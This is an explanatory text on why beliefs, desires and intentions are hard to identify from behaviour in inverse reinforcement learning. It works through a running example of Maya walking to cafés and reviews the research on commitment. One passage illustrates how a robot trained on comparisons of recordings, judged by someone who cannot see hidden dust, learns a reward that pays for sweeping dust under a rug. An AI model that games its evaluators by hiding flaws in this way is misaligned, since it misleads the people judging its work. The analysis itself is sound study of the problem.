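Most of the algorithms that infer beliefs needed help from their designers, who set the rewards, recorded what the actor perceived, or assumed that the actor's beliefs were fairly accurate. More observations could not have replaced this help. Suppose a colleague watches Maya walk the same street for fifty years and learns the exact probability of each of her steps. Many combinations of belief and desire would still predict those probabilities, but they would make different predictions about what she will do when something changes. This is a problem of identifiability, the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity the observer wants to infer.

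### When the observer knows what the actor believes

Even if the colleague knows everything Maya believes, she can't fully determine what Maya wants. In 1999 Andrew Ng and his colleagues described potential shaping, a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are best. It assigns any number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and defines a new reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

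For each step, we add the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtract the potential of the current state. Over a whole walk, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever Maya does next.

On Maya's street, each step has a reward of −1 and $\gamma = 1$. Let the potential be minus the number of steps to the café. A step towards the café then has a reward of 0 and a step away has −2. These rewards describe somebody who doesn't mind walking and has no particular wish for coffee, but dislikes moving away from the café. The two steps still differ in value by 2, so their softmax probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12.

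Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains when the actor follows the maximum-entropy model. The observer can choose any number $v(s)$ as the value of being in each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The $n$ missing numbers are the values of the states. If the observer sets every value to 0 and $\beta = 1$, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. For Maya, that is −0.13 for a step towards the café and −2.13 for a step away. These are the rewards of the person who dislikes moving away from the café, with 0.13 subtracted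 from each.

Different rewards for the possible outcomes of an action can also give the same expected reward. Suppose a coffee machine works half the time. If Maya values coffee at 10 and no coffee at 0, trying the machine has an expected reward of 5. The expected reward is also 5 if she values both outcomes at 5 because she likes pressing the button, or if she values no coffee at 10 and coffee at 0.

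Neither ambiguity does any harm while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that an observer with a correct softmax or maximum-entropy model will learn a reward function that ranks all policies in the true order. The ambiguities cause problems when the environment changes. For example, if a repair makes the machine work 90% of the time, its expected reward is 9, 5 or 1, depending on which of the three accounts of Maya is used.

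Suppose the street changes too: roadworks block the pavement to the left of the office, and a new passage on the right leads straight to the café. An observer who recorded the shaped rewards by direction, as "left 0, right −2", will expect Maya to keep pushing against the barrier. An observer who recorded them by where each step leads will avoid this mistake, because the potentials also cancel in the new street. But Maya's behaviour in the old street gave the observer no evidence for choosing between the two records.

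Changed circumstances can therefore also remove the ambiguity. Suppose Maya can have tea now, worth $t$, or set out for a coffee worth $c$ that she will get one step later. With $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of her odds of choosing tea is $t - \gamma c$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the observer measures −1.4, tea could be worth 4 and coffee 6, or tea 1.3 and coffee 3. If the observer measures 1 for a second person with the same tastes but $\gamma = 0.5$, only the first pair fits both people. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determines the reward function up to an added constant, as long as the two situations differ enough in how actions affect the future.

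A deadline can similarly help an observer identify rewards. In the last minute of her break, Maya has almost no future to plan for, so her choice mostly reveals immediate rewards. Her earlier choices then reveal how she values what comes later. Cao and colleagues show that this is enough if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied places.

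Two environments that barely differ aren't much use in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The result about discount factors requires two people who want the same things, or one person whose patience changes while her tastes stay the same.

An observer can restrict the reward function instead. Rawat and Rust describe adversarial IRL, a 2018 method that learns a reward and a potential separately, so that the potential, rather than the reward, can capture whatever depends on the training environment. In one test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A program trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely, while one that used the separated reward learned to crawl. The proof that the method recovers the true reward assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and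 that rewards depend only on the state.

Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, which supplies exactly the $n$ missing numbers. In a model of people reading serial fiction, they might assume that giving up on the story is always worth 0. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the readers' behaviour perfectly, and only its predictions for changed circumstances are less accurate.

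### When beliefs can vary too

None of these results lets the observer discover what the actor believes. Cao and colleagues' formula works for any transition probabilities, so the observer can insert any that Maya might believe, however strange, and obtain a reward function under which her observed policy makes sense. If the rewards are unrestricted, watching her in one environment therefore can't rule out any belief about what her actions do.

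Rawat and Rust make a similar point by counting. On a street with ten positions and two actions, the policy has 10 free numbers, while the reward function has 20 and the believed transition probabilities have 180. They credit the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, among others, with proving that choices alone don't determine preferences, beliefs and the discount factor together, in a paper published in 2002. Wei and colleagues reduced this ambiguity with a prior on the expert's accuracy.

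Knowing most of the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one café is far away and worth 2 to Maya after subtracting the effort of getting there. Another is near and costs 1 to reach. It is worth $u$ to her if it's open and nothing if it's closed, and she believes that it is open with probability $b$. Going there has an expected value of $bu - 1$, so with $\beta = 1$ she goes to the far café with probability

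$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{\,bu-1}}$$

This is 0.73 whenever $bu = 2$. The table shows three pairs of belief and desire that meet this condition, and how often she would go to the far café with each.

| Believed chance that the near café is open | Worth of the near café if open | On an ordinary day | After learning it's open | After learning it's closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 73% | 95% |
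| 0.5 | 4 | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 73% | 0.1% | 95% |

In the first row, Maya is sure that the near café is open but doesn't like it much. In the last row, she loves it but thinks it is hardly ever open. The colleague can't tell which is true from any number of ordinary days, but the two descriptions predict nearly opposite behaviour on the day Maya sees an "open" sign.

The final column is the same in all three rows, so an observer can predict, without knowing $b$ or $u$, what Maya will do if the near café closes. Rawat and Rust cite results from economics showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are safe in this way even though the underlying preferences remain undetermined.

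Decision theorists discuss a general version of the problem under the name of state-dependent utility. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a person gives to state $s$, and $u(s,x)$ the value to her of getting $x$ in that state. For any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are never zero,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right]$$

so a person with beliefs $q$ and suitably rescaled values makes exactly the same choices. Leonard Savage, whose theory derives a person's probabilities from her preferences between bets, avoided this by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state.

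That assumption can fail in ordinary life. Suppose the colleague offers Maya a sandwich voucher for guessing correctly whether the near café is open, and Maya doesn't mind which way she guesses. If the voucher is always worth the same to her, she must think the chances are even. But she can't buy lunch at the café when it is closed, so the voucher might be worth twice as much to her then. In that case, she is indifferent only if she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the café is open.

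### Assuming that people are right

Economists usually separate beliefs from desires by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. If records show that the near café opens on half of all days, then $b = 0.5$ and $u = 4$. The observer can calculate $u$ only because the assumption fixed $b$. If Maya has just moved to the neighbourhood and thinks the chance is 0.2, the café is worth 10 to her, and the estimate of 4 is too low.

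Some programs implicitly assume rational expectations. Model-free IRL methods learn from recorded triples of state, action and next state, without a transition model. They use the recorded next state where the planning equation should use Maya's expectations. Averaged over many records, this is equivalent to assuming that she believed the true probabilities, which is why Rawat and Rust warn that model-free methods still make a strong assumption.

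A reader of serial fiction may keep paying because she wrongly expects each new chapter to solve the mystery. A program that infers her desires from the chapters she actually received, rather than the ones she expected, will conclude that she enjoys not finding out. Leaving beliefs unspecified is tempting in this case because nobody knows how to write down what a reader expects from the next chapter.

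An observer who knows the reward can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust report a study of where professional tennis players direct their serves. The researchers set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form that beliefs could take. This let them infer what each player believed about the chance of winning with each kind of serve, and they attributed the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. This is good evidence against rational expectations if the players care only about winning. A player who also enjoyed hitting serves down the middle would appear to overestimate how often those serves win.

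Even accurate beliefs about familiar circumstances may not determine what someone expects in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who watches an AI system and has much more information than Maya's colleague. The system maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. The observer records the system's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. The system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

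In their example, the system chooses between treatments A and B. Treatment A leaves 60% of patients healthy and treatment B 40%. Health also depends on blood pressure, which is in the better of two ranges for 40% of patients. Suppose the system must treat patients who all take a second drug that puts their blood pressure in the better range. The records show how people with naturally good blood pressure respond, but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug had improved theirs.

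Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit every record. In one, treatment A would leave 80% of the new patients healthy and treatment B 20%; in the other, A would leave 40% healthy and B 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose. The advantage the system expects from treatment A could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

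The observer can learn more from behaviour when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment, or when the observer has watched the system in several environments. But if the system knows only that blood pressures will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Nor would any record of this kind show, for example, whether the system thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group.

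These results assume that the observer knows the system's utility. If the observer doesn't know it, or doesn't know how it relates to patients' measured health, every limit on the expected advantage disappears. Bellot and colleagues show that a modest assumption restores some of these limits. If at least 90% of patients with good measured health also count as healthy by the system's own standard, the advantage of treatment A lies between −0.64 and 0.82. This range doesn't settle the choice of treatment, but it excludes the most extreme differences.

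### A small error about the world

Suppose the observer is slightly wrong about what Maya believes or how much she discounts the future. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under nearly all the usual models of behaviour, the resulting error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be small. With the wrong transition model or discount factor, the learned reward can favour different policies from the true reward.

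The reason is that changes to the reward that are undetectable under the observer's assumption may matter under the true one. An observer who assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$ can't distinguish a reward function $R$ that fits the data from $R + \gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If Maya's real discount factor is $\gamma_2$, we can rewrite the second as

$$\big[R + \gamma_2\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

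The part in brackets is equivalent to $R$ for someone with Maya's real discount factor. The rest is an extra reward for arriving in state $s'$, which can be any size because the potential can be any number. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 and a potential of 1,000 at some doorway, the observer may infer that she gets a reward of 10 for reaching that doorway.

An error in what the observer assumes Maya believes about the coffee machine has a similar effect. If the observer assumes that she gives it a 50% chance of working, adding 1,000 to the reward for coffee and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for no coffee makes no difference to the fit. If she really thinks the chance is 51%, the same change adds 20 to the expected reward of trying the machine.

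These are worst cases, and an algorithm biased towards small rewards would never choose a potential of 1,000. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often serious errors occur. Skalse and Abate later measured the size of the errors with a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order, so a change of units doesn't count as an error. They still conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

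How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program that only has to imitate someone can do well even if it infers preferences the person doesn't have. An observer who wants to understand the person needs to infer their actual preferences.

### When the behaviour is a judgement

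Learning rewards from people's comparisons of two recordings doesn't avoid the problem. Although the judge isn't carrying out a plan of her own, she still has beliefs about what will happen after each recording ends and about anything the recording didn't show.

Suppose one recording ends with somebody on the doorstep of the near café, and the other ends at the far café. A judge who prefers the second 73% of the time may think little of the near café, or she may like it and think it's probably closed. All three rows of the table fit her judgements as well as they fit Maya's walks. An algorithm that adds up only the reward within each recording will attribute her preference to the doorstep itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy described this confusion of means and ends, but here the judge may also be wrong about where the means lead.

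Omissions from the recording can cause worse errors. Suppose a cleaning robot sweeps dust under a rug, but the recording doesn't show this. The judge sees a clean floor and is 90% sure that the room is clean. A clean room is worth 5 to her and hidden dust is worth nothing, so she values this recording at 4.5. In the other recording, the robot openly cleans half the room, which is worth 3. With $\beta = 1$, she prefers the first recording about 82% of the time. An algorithm that has a record of where the dust went, and assumes that she knows too, will infer that she values hidden dust 1.5 more than a half-clean room. A robot that maximises the inferred reward will sweep more dust under the rug.

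The algorithm does better if it takes her belief into account. Write $c$ for the worth of a clean room and $h$ for the worth of hidden dust, and suppose the algorithm already knows that a half-clean room is worth 3. Her judgement then implies

$$0.9\,c + 0.1\,h = 4.5$$

which fits $c = 5$ and $h = 0$, but also $c = 4.5$ and $h = 4.5$. The engineers need other comparisons in which she can see under the rug. They also need the right belief. If the algorithm is told that hidden dust is worth nothing but assumes that she was only 50% sure the room was clean, it will infer that a clean room is worth 9.

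### What would tell them apart

A new environment helps separate $b$ from $u$ only if the change affects them differently. Moving the near café further down the street shows how much Maya minds walking, but her choices still depend only on the product $bu$. Closing the café without her knowledge doesn't change how she sets out. Maya may also have new beliefs about each new street that the observer doesn't know, so the number of unknowns grows with the data. Cao and colleagues' result avoids this problem because their observer knows the transition probabilities that the actor plans with in both environments.

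Adding a prize of known value works better. Suppose the near café starts giving every customer a biscuit, which the observer knows is worth 2 to Maya. The expected value of going there rises by $2b$, where $b$ is her probability that the café is open. She used to go there on 27% of days, and now she will go on 73% if $b$ is 1, 50% if it is 0.5, or 35% if it is 0.2. The observer can infer her belief from the increase because she gets the biscuit only if the café is open, which makes the biscuit a bet on its being open. As with any bet, the observer has to assume that the prize isn't worth more to her on the days when she wins it.

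The colleague could also tell Maya that the café is open. If Maya believes her, $b$ becomes 1, and an observer can estimate $u$ from her next choices and then use her choices on the ordinary days to estimate what $b$ was before. With 50 choices before the news and 50 after it, and the values in the middle row of the table, the standard error would be about 0.3 for $u$ and 0.1 for $b$. Telling her that the café is closed would not help, because all three rows then give the same predictions. The colleague also has to avoid changing Maya's desire along with her belief, for example by adding that the coffee is excellent. The calculation also assumes that Maya's consistency $\beta$ is known, although in practice an observer has to find out how a person turns beliefs and desires into actions.

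An observer who can't intervene can wait for moments when the actor learns something, and gaze could help identify them. Suppose the colleague sees Maya look at the café's awning when it is out. With the same probabilities as before (90% if the café is open, 20% if it's closed), a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.82, a belief of 0.2 rises to 0.53, and a belief of 1 stays the same. Maya will then choose the near café with a probability of 57%, 91% or 27% respectively, so a few such days would separate the three possibilities. However, her gaze shows only what she could have noticed, and the colleague also has to know what she thinks an awning means. People also look at things because they want them, so a long look at the café may be evidence of desire as well as a source of belief.

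Asking Maya what she believes is simpler. If she says the chance is 0.5, the near café must be worth 4 to her. Small errors in her answer matter most when the chance is low. The café is worth 10 at 0.2 and 20 at 0.1, and few people can report their confidence that precisely. Asking also reveals only the beliefs that somebody thinks to ask about, and the belief she reports on reflection may differ from the one she acts on when she is hungry.

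Without any of these, the observer has to rely on a prior. If the colleague starts with odds of 6 to 3 to 1 on the three rows of the table, she will have the same odds after a year of ordinary days, because the three rows predict each day equally well. More data can make her very sure that $bu = 2$, but it won't make her odds on the rows depend any less on her prior. Her answer needn't be arbitrary, though, because a prior can include evidence from outside the walks. For example, knowing what other people pay for coffee gives her a reason to doubt that one cup is worth 10 to Maya, and knowing that Maya moved to town last week gives her a reason to doubt that Maya is certain about the café's opening hours.

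## Where do intentions fit?

Suppose Maya's two cafés are equally good and equally far away. Even a colleague who knows exactly what Maya believes and wants can't predict which way she will go. Once Maya has decided on the left café, the colleague can predict that she will keep walking left, even if a delivery van forces her back a few paces, and that she won't promise to meet a friend at the right café in five minutes. The decision has given her an intention without changing her desires.

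People ordinarily distinguish intentions from desires. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *Desire and Intention*, propose that observers do so by content, function in reasoning and degree of commitment. On their account, a person weighs her desires against each other to arrive at an intention, which is one step away from action. An algorithm that treats an intention as the strongest desire of the moment leaves out something that people attribute to each other.

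### What an intention does

Bratman argues that people form intentions about the future, rather than deciding what to do at each moment, because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) summarises this theory, which he had developed in a book five years earlier.

An intention helps by settling a question. Once Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, he can stop thinking about which day to leave and start thinking about how to get to the airport. His plan is partial, and he fills it in as the time approaches. His plans also limit which options he considers. He doesn't consider the afternoon limousine to the airport because he plans to meet an old friend then, so he weighs cost against convenience only for a taxi and a bus that leave later. Bratman calls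 this a filter of admissibility. Desires don't have to pass this filter, so he can want two things he believes conflict, though he can't rationally intend both.

People also tend not to reconsider their intentions. Suppose a man on his way to the theatre learns of a string quartet concert that he could attend instead. If he stopped to compare the two, he might choose the concert. But thinking again takes effort, and he may have arranged other plans around the theatre. If the concert isn't enough better to justify the effort and disruption, it is reasonable for him to go to the theatre, even though someone deciding from scratch would choose the concert. He usually can't work out whether reconsidering is worth the trouble, because that would take more deliberation. Bratman therefore holds that not reconsidering is reasonable if it comes from a habit that serves the person well enough in the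 long run. Some news does require him to reconsider, such as learning that he can't get to the theatre.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), put the theory into logic, partly as a specification for artificial agents. They define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. In simplified form, an agent with a persistent goal $p$, adopted for a reason $q$, believes that $p$ isn't true yet and keeps $p$ as a goal until it believes one of these things:

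- $p$ is now true;
- $p$ will never be true;
- $q$ no longer holds.

An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it and of having believed just beforehand that one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out success by accident. In an old philosophical example, Tom plans to poison his uncle and, on the way to buy the poison, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Tom has what he wanted but hasn't carried out his intention. A reward function that gives him 10 when his uncle dies can't distinguish the accident from the poisoning he planned.

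The definition lets an agent change its mind only if one of three conditions holds. Let $p$ be "Maya is at the left café" and $q$ be "Maya wants coffee". If roadworks add half an hour to her walk and the right café is just beside her, none of the conditions holds, so she has to keep going left. We could change $q$ to "the left café is the nearest", but then she would give up as soon as the van made her step back. Bratman's account allows for something between the two, but the logic can represent it only if somebody works out in advance which reasons for changing her mind should count.

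### Why a planner doesn't commit

The policy of an MDP depends only on the present state. If Maya is halfway between two equally good cafés, the policy gives a step left and a step right the same probability, whether she has just come out of her office or has been heading left for ten minutes. Whether she recomputes the policy at each step or computes it once and remembers it makes no difference, because an optimal policy already lists what she would choose in every state if she thought it through again. In Bratman's terms, the planner reconsiders at every step without any time or effort.

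The reward function doesn't capture the intention, because it records what outcomes are worth, and deciding on the left café doesn't make its coffee better. The right café's coffee is also still worth 10 and still affects the value of every state, so the planner keeps including it in its calculations.

A modeller can add a memory to the state, as in a reward machine, to record which café Maya set out for, and give her 4 extra points for reaching it. This makes her persist, but it turns her decision into another desire. Bratman denies that an intention is a basic reason of this kind. He thinks intentions matter because planning in general helps people get what they want. The two accounts predict different behaviour. If Maya gets 4 points for finishing whatever she starts, she should decide to touch a lamp post three steps away, walk there, and end up a point ahead. People don't usually invent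 errands just to finish them.

### Staying on course after a push

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether people persist when a planner would not. They had 50 students move a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to reach one quickly and in as few steps as possible, and didn't mention intentions. At each step there was a 10% chance that a random drift would push the character into a nearby square.

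In the tenth and last round, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a participant made a move that favoured one restaurant over the other, the program pushed the character one square in the opposite direction. This left the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. Even so, 35 of the 50 participants went on to their original choice. A softmax MDP planner switched to the nearer restaurant in all 50 of its runs. In a questionnaire afterwards, no participant reported noticing anything odd about the last drift.

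Two extra steps take little effort, and some participants may not have counted the steps. A simpler theory than Bratman's could also explain their persistence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a program would persist to some extent if it picked a restaurant at random and headed for it until it arrived.

Their next experiments are harder to explain this way. Participants came to a crossroads where two paths were equally short, but one led to only one restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The MDP planner favored neither path. When 20 participants reached the crossroads after four steps, they chose the single-restaurant path about 86% of the time. In a repeat with 31 people online, the figure was 64%, but it fell to 34% when the crossroads came at the start. Another 30 people saw the same maps with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths kept both options open. They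 had no clear preference. A program that had picked its restaurant at random would not favor the single-restaurant path, since the other path leads to its chosen restaurant too. People apparently take a few steps to commit to a restaurant, and then prefer a route that removes the alternative.

The strength of commitment varies a lot. In another experiment, 20 people collected dots, with two on the screen at any time. Whenever they reached one, a new one appeared elsewhere. Participants favoured the dot that was already there, and when the two were equally far away, they set off towards the old one about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards the new one. But the fitted regression implies that less than one extra step of distance would cancel this preference. When the old dot was five steps farther away than the new one, they chose it only 17% of the time, though they chose a new dot that was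 five steps farther away even less often, 4% of the time.

Company also makes people more likely to keep to their original choice. In a follow-up, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the restaurant task with groups of 50. After the deliberate push, 56% of people kept to their original restaurant when they were alone in a room, compared with 86% when somebody sat behind them reading a book, 88% when they played alongside a program they took for another person, and 92% when they played alongside a real person. The instructions said it didn't matter whether the two players chose the same restaurant.

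### A preference that isn't there

An observer who doesn't allow for commitment will explain it as a desire. Suppose Maya is heading for café A when the van forces her back, so that A is now 5 steps away and B is 3. Each step costs 1. If the two coffees are worth the same, walking to B is better by 2, so a softmax planner with $\beta = 1$ goes to B 88% of the time. Now suppose that Maya persists with A 88% of the time, as participants did alongside the program. If we treat this as a single choice between two walks, the observer calculates

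$$(r_A - 5) - (r_B - 3) = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_A - r_B \approx 4$$

The observer concludes that coffee from A is worth 4 more to Maya, when it is worth the same. On days when she starts equally far from both, the observer will expect her to choose A 98% of the time, but she'll choose it half the time. A machine that fetches her coffee will walk up to four extra steps to get it from A.

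The same calculation gives a difference of about 2.2 for the 56% who persisted alone and 4.4 for the 92% who played alongside a real person. An observer would have to conclude that the coffee is more valuable when someone else joins in. A higher $\beta$ reduces the inferred difference, but never below 2, because someone who usually takes the longer walk must appear to value its destination enough to make up for the extra distance.

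More data of the same kind changes the error without correcting it. On other days, Maya sets out for B, the van forces her towards A, but she still goes to B. One reward function can't make each coffee worth 4 more than the other, so the observer has to treat the coffees as equally valuable and explain why she takes the longer walk 88% of the time. If the observer can adjust the cost of walking, a reward of +1 per step fits these choices perfectly, and Maya appears to enjoy walking. If the observer can adjust only $\beta$, the best value is 0, and she appears to choose at random. Data from days without a van would contradict both explanations, since Maya then walks straight to a café.

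Human observers may avoid this mistake. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster, reports two experiments in which people expected others to plan consistently with their intentions when their desires conflicted. If so, an algorithm that doesn't represent commitment is a poor model of the observer as well as of the actor.

Commitment does make a person's destination easier to infer. Cheng and colleagues gave an inverse planning program the recorded walks from the crossroads experiments. The program identified the final destination sooner from people's walks than from the planner's, because people had taken the path that revealed their destination. A committed person's next steps are therefore easier to predict, even though her rewards are harder to infer.

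### What inverse reinforcement learning calls an intention

The program could follow people's walks because it assumed a fixed goal for each one. If the reward function contains only café A, the van changes nothing, since A is still the only place worth going. The model produces persistence by leaving out the alternative, so it can't explain why 15 of the 50 students switched.

Many methods that claim to infer intentions use the word for something like an actor's target or next action. For example, in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) train a neural network to predict both, which they call the actor's intentions. In IRL, "intention" more often refers to one of several reward functions.

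Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues published an influential method of this kind in 2011. The observer has a collection of unlabelled walks and assumes that each came from one of a few reward functions. The algorithm first guesses each function and calculates how likely each walk is to have come from it. It then refits every function to the walks, giving more weight to those that probably belong to it, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Maya's walks to A and B would fall into two clusters, and the false preference would disappear, because in the A cluster she wants only A. But if the collection also included Sam's walks, the algorithm might form clusters for Maya and Sam in the same way, so a cluster can represent a decision, a lasting taste or a different person.

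Options come closer to Bratman's account. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced them in 1999 for planning in units larger than single actions. An option has a set of states where it can begin, a policy to follow, and a rule for when it ends. "Go to café A" might end when Maya arrives or finds the café closed, which match two of Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal. Until then, she follows the option's policy, even after the van forces her back. A plan made of options can also be partial, because she can decide to go to A now and work out the route later. Cheng and colleagues describe a related model, by Jara-Ettinger and others, in which an agent chooses an order for several destinations and then pursues them one at a time.

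Sutton and colleagues also proved that a planner never loses expected reward by interrupting an option whenever switching has a higher value. A reward-maximising Maya would therefore drop "go to A" as soon as B became nearer, unless reconsidering took effort. If that effort outweighed the 2 steps she would save, she would do better to carry on, much as in Bratman's theatre example. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this explains all their results. Some of their grids had no obstacles, so planning a new route took very little effort. Working out which path at a crossroads leads to only one restaurant also takes effort.

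Neuroscientists have used rewards that change over time to model animal behaviour. In 2022 Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow modelled mice exploring a labyrinth, using a reward function that combined several maps of the maze in gradually changing proportions. In a 2025 paper, Jingyang Ke and colleagues instead modelled an animal as having several hidden modes, each with its own reward function, and let the chance of changing mode depend on the animal's location. This is a sensible way to describe a mouse that drinks, explores and goes home, but a mouse that leaves the water because it is no longer thirsty has changed its desires and need not have formed or completed any intention. To find evidence of commitment, an experimenter could open a nearer source of water while the mouse was on its way to the usual one.

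The simplest switching model also gets the reasons for switching wrong. Suppose Maya has a 5% chance of changing her target at each step. When the van forces her back, she'll keep to A with 95% probability, whether B is now two steps nearer or twenty. People in the dot experiment were much more likely to switch when switching saved more steps. A model whose switching depends on location could learn this pattern, but it would have to learn it place by place instead of deriving it from the number of steps Maya would save.

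| Method | Keeps to one aim | Gives it up for a reason | Rules out conflicting plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal per walk | always | no | no |
| Clustering walks by reward | for the whole walk | no | no |
| Options and subgoals | until the ending rule applies | if the ending rule includes the reason | only if the designer adds a check |
| Switching rewards | until the next switch | only as far as location predicts it | no |

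The last column matters for inferring desires too. Suppose there is an excellent café across the river, but Maya has a dentist's appointment at four and couldn't get back in time. She has already decided to go to the dentist, so she never considers that café. IRL assumes that a person compared every option she didn't take and found it worse, so the observer will infer that Maya doesn't like the café. The observer could add the appointment to the state, but would have to know about it first.

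### Intended and merely foreseen effects

So far, intentions have been decisions about what to do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes these from the intention *with which* somebody acts, which is what she aims to achieve by acting. In its example, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He discovers that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping for the money. He knows that he is poisoning the people inside, but he doesn't intend to. An assassin at the same pump would make the same movements but intend to kill them.

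We might tell the men apart by what each is committed to. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can foresee a side effect without intending it, because the agent isn't committed to bringing it about. If somebody fits a filter that removes the poison, the assassin will look for another way to kill the people in the house, while the paid man will go on pumping.

A second approach identifies intentions by finding which effects explain the choice. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes models from 2015 and 2018 that represent an action in an influence diagram, a graph of how choices and events lead to outcomes the actor cares about. The models compare what the actor did with what would have happened otherwise to separate intended outcomes from side effects. They also predicted people's judgements of intention and moral permissibility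 in a range of dilemmas. These judgements come in degrees, which Kleiman-Weiner explains partly by the observer's uncertainty about what the actor intended.

The 2018 model, by Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, includes a formal definition. Let $a$ be the action, $U$ the actor's utility, and $\text{REF}$ a set of alternative actions. The actor intends to affect a set of variables $O$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\leq\; \max_{a' \in \text{REF}} \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid a',\; O \text{ as it would have been under } a\big]$$

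and this isn't true of any smaller part of $O$. In other words, if the actor could have these results anyway, he would no longer need to do $a$. The full definition also counts each member of such a set as something he intends to affect.

Suppose the money is worth 10 to the paid man, the effort of pumping is worth -1, and the deaths don't matter to him. Pumping is then worth 9 and staying at home is worth 0. If he were going to get the money anyway, staying at home would be worth 10 and he wouldn't pump, so he intends to get the money. If the people were going to die anyway, staying at home would still be worth 0 and he would still pump, so he doesn't intend their deaths. Now suppose his employer pays him only if they die. If their deaths were certain, he would get the money without pumping, so under the definition he intends the deaths as a means, which seems right.

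The definition also gives a reasonable answer if the deaths merely please him. Suppose he is paid for pumping, as before, and the deaths are worth 0.5 to him. Pumping is now worth 9.5, and with the money guaranteed he would do better to stay at home, so he still doesn't intend the deaths. If they were worth 2, pumping would be worth 11, and guaranteeing the money alone would no longer keep him at home, so he would intend both the money and the deaths. An effect that he welcomes counts as intended here only if it would be enough to make him pump once the money was guaranteed.

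The observer needs the actor's utilities to apply the definition, but may not be able to infer them from watching him pump. Pumping is also worth 9 to an assassin who doesn't care about the money and values the deaths at 10. With $\beta = 1$, both men pump more than 99.9% of the time. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the situation, for example by paying both men in advance whether or not they pump. The man who was pumping for the money then pumps only 27% of the time, while the assassin pumps as often as before. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of definition from single actions to policies, and uses it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

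A person who keeps to an earlier decision causes a problem for the definition. After the van has forced Maya back, coffee from A is worth $10 - 5 = 5$ and coffee from B is worth $10 - 3 = 7$, so going to B would be better even if nothing were guaranteed. The empty set is therefore the smallest set that satisfies the inequality. By this definition, Maya intends nothing by walking to A, even though she is clearly going there for coffee.

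We can fix this by leaving B out of the alternatives, because Maya's decision has already ruled it out, which is Bratman's filter of admissibility again. If her only alternative is to stay where she is, a guaranteed coffee would make the walk unnecessary, so she intends to get coffee. To identify Maya's current aim, the observer has to know which options she stopped considering when she made her plan, and her reward function doesn't include that information.

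## How does the observer know how a person turns beliefs and desires into actions?

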